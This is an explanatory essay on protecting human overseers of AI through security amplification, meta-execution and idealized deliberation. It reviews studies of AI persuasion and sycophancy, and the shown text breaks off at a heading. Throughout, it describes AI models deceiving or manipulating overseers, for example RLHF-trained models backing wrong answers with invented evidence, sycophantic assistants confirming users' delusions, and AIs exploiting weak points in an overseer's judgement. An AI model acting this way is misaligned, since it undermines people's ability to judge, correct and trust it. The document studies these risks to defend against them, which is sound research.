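# Security amplification and idealized deliberation as protection for human overseers of AI

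## What does an overseer need protecting from?

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, sometimes working with AI help, whose judgement is used to train, correct or instruct an AI system. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on overseers. The system proposes an action, the overseer approves or refuses it, and those verdicts shape what the system does next. But overseers get tired, fall for tricks, and change their minds under influences they would have refused if they had recognized them in advance. Two lines of research try to address these weaknesses through the design of the oversight process. Security amplification divides the overseer's work into pieces too small to contain a complete harmful input. Idealized deliberation replaces the overseer's actual verdict with the one the same person would reach given more time, more knowledge and less pressure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano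 did much of the early work between 2014 and 2018, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, raised many of the objections.

### Why so much rests on a person's judgement

Suppose a transport planner in a city government works with an AI assistant. The assistant drafts plans, such as rerouting a bus line or putting a maintenance contract out to tender, and she approves or rejects each one. Her verdicts can act as a gate, so that no plan goes ahead without her approval. They can also act as a training signal, if engineers adjust the assistant to produce more of what she approves. An approval-directed assistant estimates how highly she would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

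Training an AI to seek the planner's considered approval is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good transit system is. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that tasks like this one have no automatic measure, and that evidence of how a transit design performs takes about ten years to arrive. Developers therefore use a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are. An AI that optimizes hard for the proxy may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The planner's considered approval is a better target than a satisfaction score, but an AI optimizing for it can deceive or manipulate the planner in the same way.

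One proposed remedy has the planner judge plans before the assistant acts on them. A plan to brainwash her then scores badly, because she scores it before she has been brainwashed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes finds the idea promising but lists its gaps in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). A capable AI would need billions or trillions of these evaluations, so a learned imitation of the planner has to do the scoring, and problems arise wherever its judgments differ from hers. The planner also judges a description of the plan, and a wide enough search over descriptions may turn up one that makes her approve just by reading it.

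Designs that follow instructions depend on the overseer just as heavily. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". Corrigibility is a closely related idea. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps the people in charge find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and leaves them in effective control. Such an AI turns off when the overseer presses the off button because that is what she prefers.

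Christiano is optimistic about corrigibility because he thinks a corrigible assistant would help correct its own small errors. An assistant that is slightly wrong about what the planner wants can still tell that she would want the mistake corrected, so it helps her correct it, and the error shrinks. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" because a system that starts close enough drifts towards acceptable behaviour. But the system drifts towards whatever the planner prefers, so if something changes her preferences, a corrigible assistant goes along with the change.

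The person who trains a system may also not be the one who instructs it. A company's engineers might supply the training judgements while the planner, their customer, gives the instructions. Both are overseers, and protecting the engineers does not protect the planner.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

A planner can judge a bus diversion on her own. Comparing two designs for an entire transit system is much harder, especially if the designs come from an AI that knows more than she does. Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, a training scheme meant to extend her judgement to questions of that size.

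Suppose the question is whether the city should build a tram network or a fleet of express buses. The planner puts three subquestions to copies of the current AI model:

- Which design is more useful to residents?
- Which costs less in total?
- What could go wrong with each?

The subquestions follow an example in the paper, but the tram, the buses and the answers are invented. Suppose the copies reply that trams would carry more people but miss the two poorest districts, that the buses cost a third less over thirty years, and that the tram needs a risky tunnel while the buses need lanes that drivers tend to block. The planner chooses the buses. The replies did not determine her choice. While combining them, she made the value judgement that serving the poor districts mattered more to her than total ridership.

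This is the amplification step, written Amplify^H(X) for a human H working with several copies of a model X. In the distillation step, engineers train X to predict the combined answer directly, without going through the subquestions. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. At the start X answers at random, so the planner is effectively alone. X soon learns the simple answers she can give unaided. She can then use its help to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns those too. Each round only has to help a little. If the planner with ten copies does ten per cent better than one copy alone, X still has something to learn from.

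HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for an idealized limit of this process. Each subquestion goes to a perfect copy of the planner, who can put subquestions to further copies, and so on. If everyone asks three subquestions, the tenth level below the top holds 59,049 planners. Nobody could literally run this, but it is useful because it lets us ask separately whether the imagined tree would give answers the planner ought to trust and whether a trained model would behave like the tree.

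Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that breaks questions down, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This result is encouraging for efficiency but has no bearing on the overseer's safety, because the human's part was played by a hand-written algorithm rather than a person who could be tired, tricked or persuaded.

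The stakes are higher when a real person fills that role. The hope is that X will learn the planner's value judgements as well as her competence. Any distortion in her judgement by then will also enter the model, and then affect the help she gets in the next round.

### Chance error, narrow exploit, value corruption

The planner can go wrong in three ways that call for different protection.

A chance error is a lapse that the overseer would have avoided on another day. Late on a Friday, for example, the assistant asks permission to run a command that would erase the city's ridership records, and she clicks yes, as she did for the forty requests before it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's AI coding assistant approved 97% of requests for permission to run individual commands. In a separate study, researchers inserted one plainly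 dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Users also rejected 39% of the assistant's plans, as opposed to its individual commands, so people apparently do scrutinize something when it looks like a decision.

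More reviewers help against chance error. If five people with that 13.6% catch rate reviewed the same command and any of them could veto it, they would stop it about 52% of the time, provided their errors were independent. But five planners at the end of the same long day will tend to miss the same things.

A narrow exploit causes a wrong verdict that the same person would reject if they saw how it came about. Suppose engineers train the assistant on thousands of the planner's verdicts, and she happens to be lenient with any plan that opens with a photograph of children at a school crossing. Because training rewards whatever she approves, every plan soon opens with the photograph, including those with ruinous contracts in the annex. If she saw a chart of her approvals with and without the picture, she would reverse half her decisions. The photograph is an attack in the sense that matters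 for oversight, an input that makes an overseer stop judging cooperatively, even though no attacker chose it. Adding reviewers helps little if they are copies of her, as in HCH, because a picture that works on one copy works on all of them.

Attacks and chance errors can be hard to separate, because an attacker can exploit an ordinary lapse. For example, an attacker who knows that refusals fall to 5% after fifty prompts can wait until the fifty-first to attack.

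Value corruption is a change in what a person cares about, or in how they reason about it, that they would not have endorsed beforehand but may endorse afterwards. The planner began her career caring most about districts with no other way to get to work. Over a year of conversations, the assistant argues that only total travel time saved should count. It never lies, and it answers every question she asks. But its understanding of moral philosophy relies too heavily on one type of argument, and it is very good at making arguments easy to follow, so she comes to agree with it. Dai described this pattern in a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018): an honest AI with a slightly biased view of ethics offers to discuss a value with its user, who notices nothing wrong and is persuaded of a mistaken view.

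Disclosure doesn't help here, though it would have exposed the photograph. If the planner read the full transcript of the year, she may well say that it shows how she came to the right view. Asking her again another morning also fails, because she now gives the same answer every morning.

Her case is also hard to distinguish from ordinary moral learning, which people often resist beforehand and are glad of later, so the earlier self is not always the wiser one. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difficulty with a billionaire who wants to give money to a good charity, has only some loosely connected ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks for help in working it out. A helper could steer the billionaire towards charities that have low administrative costs, help animals, or help people close to home, and any of these would fit the billionaire's existing ideas. In another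 of Armstrong's cases, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as they would have in their prime, but remembers that prime inaccurately and too favorably. An instruction to keep the user in control doesn't specify which version of the user should be in control.

### Dai's two problems

How much to worry about value corruption depends on how robust human judgement is, and Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that it may be quite fragile. An image classifier can label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel one after changes too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Classifiers also do badly on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, a problem known as distributional shift. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of these faults.

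In discussions around that post, Dai made a stronger claim. He suggested that people may judge sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, with no clear border and bad behaviour all around it, whereas people tend to think of their bad judgements as rare bugs in a program that mostly works. His example was a computer game that turns out to have evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether the answer changes if the game is saved but will never be resumed, or if two identical copies are running and only one is stopped. Human moral instincts formed in a world without such cases. Refusing to shut anything down is not a safe default either, because it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

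One objection is that people can reason as well as react. A person who senses that a situation is strange can slow down, and people have used explicit reasoning to cope well with environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai partly agreed but replied that reasoning is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, in the form of extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. People can use instinct and reasoning to check each other, which often protects them against other humans, though it fails in cults and conspiracy theories. Dai doubted it would protect them against a much stronger optimizer.

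This argument rests on analogy and doesn't estimate how big the sensible region is, but it may not need to for the purposes of oversight. The planner could go her whole career without leaving the region by accident and still be at risk if a capable system searches, deliberately or not, for inputs that take her out of it.

Dai describes two dangers. The first is that a well-meaning AI may corrupt human values by accident. It could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development cannot keep up. It could offer them pleasures they find irresistible, as video games and social media already do for some. By trying to learn what a person most wants, it could in effect search for adversarial examples to that person's values. And if a person asked for a moral argument, it could supply one that is wrong but overwhelmingly convincing.

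The second problem is that other people may use their AIs to corrupt someone's values deliberately. Dai thinks attack is easier than defence. An AI that manipulates the planner on behalf of a construction firm can measure its success by whether she starts favouring the firm. An AI that defends her has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. She could cut off all outside contact, but then she would stop learning from other people. Dai adds that people with simple, settled values have an advantage because they can tell their AIs to block anything that might change their minds, while someone who is still unsure what matters has reason to keep listening.

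Even a careful assistant will meet choices it cannot make without the planner, and asking her may corrupt her. An assistant that is too cautious will get nothing done, but one that isn't cautious enough will corrupt her while trying to help.

One family of safeguards limits what the overseer sees. It includes security amplification and meta-execution, a procedure in which no single agent sees the whole input. Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) describes a drawback of this approach, which is that large pieces of a task may corrupt the person who reads them, while small pieces may leave out what that person needs to judge well. The other family replaces the overseer with an idealized version. The assistant would then answer to a hypothetical planner whom the construction firm can't reach and who has as long as she likes to think about the trams. She might be simulated in a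 quiet, familiar place.

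## How far can AI shift what people judge and value?

How much protection an overseer needs depends partly on how easily AI sways people. Researchers have run experiments on this with tens of thousands of participants. Most of these experiments measured whether people accepted a wrong answer or changed their opinion on a political issue. Only a few looked at what people care about, where value corruption would appear, and hardly any followed participants for longer than a few months.

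### Verdicts on a single answer

Engineers usually train language models on people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and engineers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether this makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about a long story and to write short programs. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to check each program.

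After the training, the checkers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The checkers also got worse at catching errors. In one version of the story task, they approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the checkers' simple tests.

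Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious faults in the training. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The model being trained saw an extract too short to answer 86–88% of the questions, so making things up was about the best it could do. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human checks.

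The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its findings about the checkers are stronger, because the checkers did approve most of the wrong answers once those came with a plausible argument. A reward model without access to the story is much like an overseer without the information she needs to judge a plan.

More recent experiments skip the training and give people an assistant that is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects like physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the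 time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

In a preliminary test, people got fewer than half of the questions right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. They tended to trust it from the start and to stop only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In a further experiment, participants also trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% against 65%). The transport planner will usually be in the same position as the participants who got no feedback, because it takes so long to find out whether a transit design works.

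People notice some AI errors without feedback. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but too little to be a good basis for an oversight process.

An overseer also needs to be able to say "I don't know", because that can prompt a closer look. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI largely stopped answering "I don't know". They answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right, and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often, so at least part of the problem was a lack of motivation to check.

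AI can also make people's judgments more accurate. In a debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41% to 58% after they followed such debates. The judges could still be influenced, but the procedure made the better argument more likely to persuade them.

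The mistakes in all these experiments look like narrow exploits. The questions had correct answers, and most participants would presumably correct a wrong answer once they saw the right one. Jones and colleagues' feedback condition supports this, since participants in it largely stopped following the assistant that kept misleading them.

### Beliefs about public issues

Political opinions are harder to classify because they have no correct answer to check against. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on them, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model was told to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

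In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they were initially opposed.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts. Telling the model to supply lots of information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it personal details about the participant added less than half a point. Asking for more information also made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, because explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

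One part of this experiment comes close to what Dai worries about, an optimizer searching for inputs that change a person's mind. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With a small open model, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. With commercial models, the average gain was only about 0.6 points.

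A crude search, which picked the best of a dozen replies, did find more persuasive messages, but none that changed people's minds almost automatically. This is weak evidence about what a stronger search would find, because picking from a dozen replies is a very limited form of optimization and the models that wrote them all produced fairly ordinary political arguments.

AI is also more persuasive than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it.

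Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead disappeared. Such a cap could help an overseer, but it would only bring the AI down to the level of a champion debater, who can still change people's minds.

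Participants were bad at telling when the AI was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The planner's sense that an adviser is being honest with her may therefore be a very weak check.

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiment, 36–42% of it remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But an overseer may talk to an assistant every day, and the effect of one conversation is weak evidence of what repeated conversations would do.

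Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated exposure directly. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

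Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

This is largely because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention of it. This is reassuring about elections but less so about overseers. The planner talks to her assistant about transport because that is her job, so an assistant with a slant on transport would have chances to influence her all day.

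Velez and colleagues found that users with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded than others. However, the third of users with the most predicted openings averaged only 1.9 persuasive conversations over the whole period, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest. We can't infer from such a small difference what happens after several hundred such conversations.

A smaller test within the same project is closer to the planner's situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was modest, but it came from a single task on an assigned subject.

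These numbers measure how far people's views can be moved, but not whether people have been corrupted. That depends on which views they end up with and how they come to hold them. For example, Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. This is a larger shift than their own open conversation produced, and most people would call it an improvement.

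The political experiments also don't separate changes in belief from changes in values. Someone who turns against basic income may have learned that it costs more than they thought, or may have come to care less about poverty. The first seems more likely to me in the average case, because the persuasion came mostly from information, but the surveys recorded only agreement with a policy.

### Assistants that agree too much

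Sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them, can mislead someone without a single false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes a perfectly rational person whose assistant picks examples to fit the person's own hypothesis, h*. The examples d then come from the distribution p(d|h*) instead of from the world. The person mistakes them for ordinary evidence and becomes very confident in h* on very little evidence.

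Suppose the planner suspects that roadworks cause most of the city's late buses. To use invented figures, roadworks cause 80% of delays if she is right and 40% if she is wrong. She starts out undecided, and she is in fact wrong. A random sample of ten delays would typically include four caused by roadworks, which would leave her about 98% sure that her suspicion was false.

An agreeable assistant shows her ten delays that match the hunch, eight of them caused by roadworks. Each of those eight doubles the odds that the hunch is right, and each of the other two divides the odds by three. The odds therefore rise from even to 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1. She is now 97% sure of something false, although every example was genuine. Her confidence may then lead her to ask narrower questions, which bring more examples of the same kind.

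The measured effect is much smaller than in this example. When participants used a standard GPT model to help them find the rule behind some numbers, their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, between the first and third rounds.

Sycophancy has also affected how people see their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a less agreeable one. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to make amends. They also trusted their AI more. Cheng and colleagues'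 2026 version in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that people were less willing to repair the relationship after a single interaction with a sycophantic AI.

In the live experiment, everyone talked to one AI or the other, so some of the gap may come from the less agreeable AI persuading people that they were at fault. The researchers also measured people's responses right after the conversation, and someone who felt vindicated then may still apologize the next day.

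In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks while most of them discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Users of a sycophantic AI became somewhat more inclined than users of a neutral one to take personal problems to the AI rather than to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). Their intellectual humility and the time they spent with other people did not change.

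*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that over three weeks, people with a sycophantic AI increasingly used it to answer subjective questions about themselves and their lives. The increase among people with a balanced AI was not statistically significant, but a direct comparison found no difference between the trends (p = 0.99), so it is difficult to tell whether sycophancy caused the change. People may come to rely more on any assistant they keep talking to.

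### Values and moral judgement

The most direct test of value change is a small study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other cases with a neutral chatbot that avoided the moral question.

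Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this figure comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the control cases stayed at about 5.4. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the pressure.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same thing again. The control cases could not easily reveal such a drift because their average started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out. Still, after they removed two outliers, their direct comparison with the control cases at two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043).

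Participants' ratings of a manager's conduct also don't directly measure their values. Participants may have heard about a mitigating circumstance and applied their existing standards. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently, which one might not expect if their values had changed.

Even a large, permanent shift might not be value corruption. To find out, researchers would have to ask participants in advance which influences on their values they would accept, then compare the answers with what happened. None of the experiments described here did this.

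Evidence from everyday use covers a huge number of real conversations, but nobody controlled what happened in them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, and for ones in which users handed the AI their moral judgements or important personal decisions.

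About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe cases of handing over moral judgement were rarer, but more common than one in 10,000. In a typical pattern, a user describes a quarrel with a partner and asks who is in the wrong, Claude declares the partner manipulative or toxic, and the user accepts this without further thought. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

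Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had already happened. They found that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and immediately regretting it. They found no case of a user's value judgements becoming distorted.

That zero offers little reassurance, because the method depends on users recognizing the harm and saying so in the same conversation. If the planner had come to believe that only total travel time matters, she would probably have thanked the AI rather than complained. Most of the users whom the researchers did find to have distorted beliefs went on believing them, which also suggests that users often don't recognize the harm.

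The individual cases are more dramatic than the rates. Some users came to believe that the police or intelligence agencies had them under coordinated surveillance, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. The conversations tended to escalate step by step. A user would raise a suspicion, Claude would emphatically confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on that.

Case reports like these are good evidence that something can happen and of how it unfolds, but not of how often AI is the cause. Someone developing delusions may look for a listener who agrees, and might have found one elsewhere or developed the delusions without one. An AI model also wrote this study's case summaries, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

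Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. A developer who trained a model directly on such ratings would reward it for these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited the AI to take over the user's judgement. This selection did not much change how often the AI's reply took over that judgement.

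## How is security amplification meant to work?

Christiano set out the problem of security amplification in October 2016. The problem is to use copies of a policy, A, to build a new policy, A⁺, for which bad inputs are much harder to find. A policy is anything that takes in inputs and responds to them, such as the transport planner or a model that imitates her. A bad input is one that makes the policy fail to do even roughly what people want. A⁺ may be much slower than A, so if A answers in a second, A⁺ can take a day.

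A model that imitates the planner shares her weaknesses, so a threat or a confusing screen that works on her will probably work on the model too. Security amplification is meant to remove these weaknesses over several rounds, without necessarily making the model more capable.

### Why difficulty matters more than frequency

The simplest measure of security, the share of inputs that are bad, would have made the planner's judgement look almost perfect. Hardly any of the transit plans that someone could write open with a photograph of children at a school crossing, so a random sample would rarely include one, even though training led to a plan that did.

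An online account is secure if guessing its password would take centuries, even though everyone knows that the right password would let a stranger in. Christiano wants the overseer to be secure in the same way, so that bad inputs may exist but finding one is infeasible.

How hard an attack is to find depends on who is looking. Someone who has studied the planner for years needs fewer attempts to find one than someone who is guessing. Christiano accepts that difficulty is not a single number and asks only that some reasonable measure of it rise a lot.

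Shortly before publishing the idea, Christiano told Dai that he would be happy to withstand attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai did not see how this made the problem easier. The two ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure or to find and fix its weak points before an attacker found them. A proof would need a formal definition of what such an attacker can't do, and people can't expect to find every weak point that a smarter attacker could find. Security amplification is an attempt to do without either method. It changes how the overseer takes in information so that her weak points become harder to reach, even though nobody knows what they are.

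Each round has to multiply the difficulty of finding an input that makes the planner misbehave, because adding to it would be far too slow. Suppose finding one takes a day of searching at first. After twenty rounds, adding a day each round would raise this to three weeks, while doubling it each round would raise it to about a million days, or almost 2,900 years.

Twenty rounds would take too much computation unless engineers distilled A⁺ into a fast model after each round. If A⁺ consults 100 copies of A, and the next policy consults 100 copies of A⁺, then ten levels require 10²⁰ copies of A.

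### Why voting is not enough

Christiano treats chance errors as a separate problem, reliability amplification, which is to combine agents that fail at random into a group that fails less often. Amplification makes this necessary because dividing up a decision creates more opportunities for error. Suppose ten copies of the planner each handle one part of a decision, and each copy goes wrong 1% of the time. If one bad part spoils the whole, the decision goes wrong almost 10% of the time.

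Voting can bring the errors back down. Suppose three independent agents each fail once in 1,000 decisions. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million. If three such groups then vote among themselves, the failure rate falls to about 27 in a trillion.

This calculation assumes that agents who are right will agree, which is harder to ensure when a question has many good answers. In Christiano's scheme, three agents talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme picks at random from the proposals with the most votes. It works only if sound agents can recognize sound proposals. In Christiano's example, agents choose at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If they can't tell which is bad, voting can't reduce the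 error rate below 1%. The scheme also fails if a bad agent is much cleverer than the other two and can persuade them.

Attacks are different because the errors are no longer independent. In a later post, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that on perhaps one day in a million he would feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of ten copies of him could reduce this to one day in a billion, since two copies would rarely feel the urge on the same day. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group's work will persuade all ten.

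Majority voting can raise the failure rate. The testers in Anthropic's study caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If three equally careful people decided by majority, they would stop it only about 5% of the time, even if their errors were independent. Voting pushes the failure rate on a given input towards zero if it starts below one half, and towards certainty if it starts above. Security amplification has to make the inputs that start above one half harder to find.

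The same figure raises doubt about whether humans are a secure enough starting point. Christiano says security amplification is probably possible only if the original policy rarely fails on random inputs, and he thinks humans meet this condition because other humans can't reliably exploit them. Most testers failed on a request to run a command, which is a fairly ordinary input. However, the overseer he has in mind is a thoughtful researcher whose colleagues have briefed them on every known danger. Such a person would presumably take more care than someone clicking through a long list of prompts.

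### Reading a sentence without seeing it

Christiano proposes a method called meta-execution, in which no agent sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning. The agents exchange messages made of text and pointers. A pointer is a label such as [1] that stands for another message or agent, and the recipient sees what it stands for only if she chooses to look.

An agent can follow a pointer, start a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by returning her own answer. Following a pointer or sending a message uses up part of a fixed budget, which might be a billion operations for the whole task. An agent who runs out has to reply at once, though she may reply that she needs more.

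Suppose a bid for the tram tunnel contains the sentence "The contractor is not paying bribes", and the question is whether the planner should ask for evidence. The sentence is invented, but it can be broken into parts in the way Christiano describes. All the agents are copies of the planner.

The top copy sees only the question, with [1] in place of the sentence. She follows the pointer and finds "the sentence with the list of words [2]", so she asks a second copy what that sentence claims. The second copy gives each word to a separate copy, who sees only that word, and asks what the word can do in a sentence. One replies that her word can name a person or a firm, another that hers reverses the meaning of what follows, and another that hers describes an action that needs an object.

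The second copy uses these replies to build a claim, "[x] has the property [y]". Here [x] stands for the copy who read "contractor", and [y] stands for a message that leads to further messages, which other copies open one at a time as they need them.

| Copy | What she reads | What she replies |
|---|---|---|
| Top copy | "Should the planner ask for evidence of [1]?" | "Yes" |
| Copy who works out the grammar | A list of pointers, and short descriptions of what each word can do | "[x] has the property [y]" |
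| Six copies with one word each | "The", "contractor", "is", "not", "paying" or "bribes" | Answers to questions about her word |
| Copy who opens [y] | "does not have the property [z]" | "It would matter if this were false" |
| Copy who opens [z] | "is currently doing [w]" | "A bidder who did this would be breaking the law" |
| Copy who opens [w] | "the action [p], with the object [q]" | "This is illegal" |

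The last copy in the table gets her answer by questioning the copies behind [p] and [q]. One tells her that the action is handing over money. The other tells her that handing over the thing is illegal. The copies then pass the answer back up, and the top copy recommends asking for evidence for a sentence that nobody has read.

Sometimes the group has to produce text, such as a letter to the contractor, and the letter too may exist only as a set of pointers. Someone can then ask for its first character, then for the rest, and so on. If a reply is unclear, they can ask simpler questions until each needs only a yes or no.

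Messages and agents never change once they exist. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps both the version of her from before she heard it and the version who remembers it. Christiano chose this mainly for simplicity, since nobody has to work out when it is safe to alter something that others rely on. It also lets a later question go to a planner whom earlier questions have not influenced.

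Handling six words took about a dozen copies and many more messages, and a thousand-word bid handled the same way would take vastly more of both. The rounds of training are supposed to reduce these numbers. In one round, a model could learn to handle single sentences securely from a group that works word by word. In the next, the copies could give whole sentences to that model and concentrate on how the sentences fit together.

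The protection is supposed to come from limiting what an attacker can show each copy. The attacker controls the bid, but only some copies read it directly, and they read it in small pieces. The rest see only messages written by other copies, who try not to write anything that would trigger a weakness. A copy checking whether the annex commits the city to more than its budget has no reason to open the photograph on the cover.

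### Magic phrases and random wording

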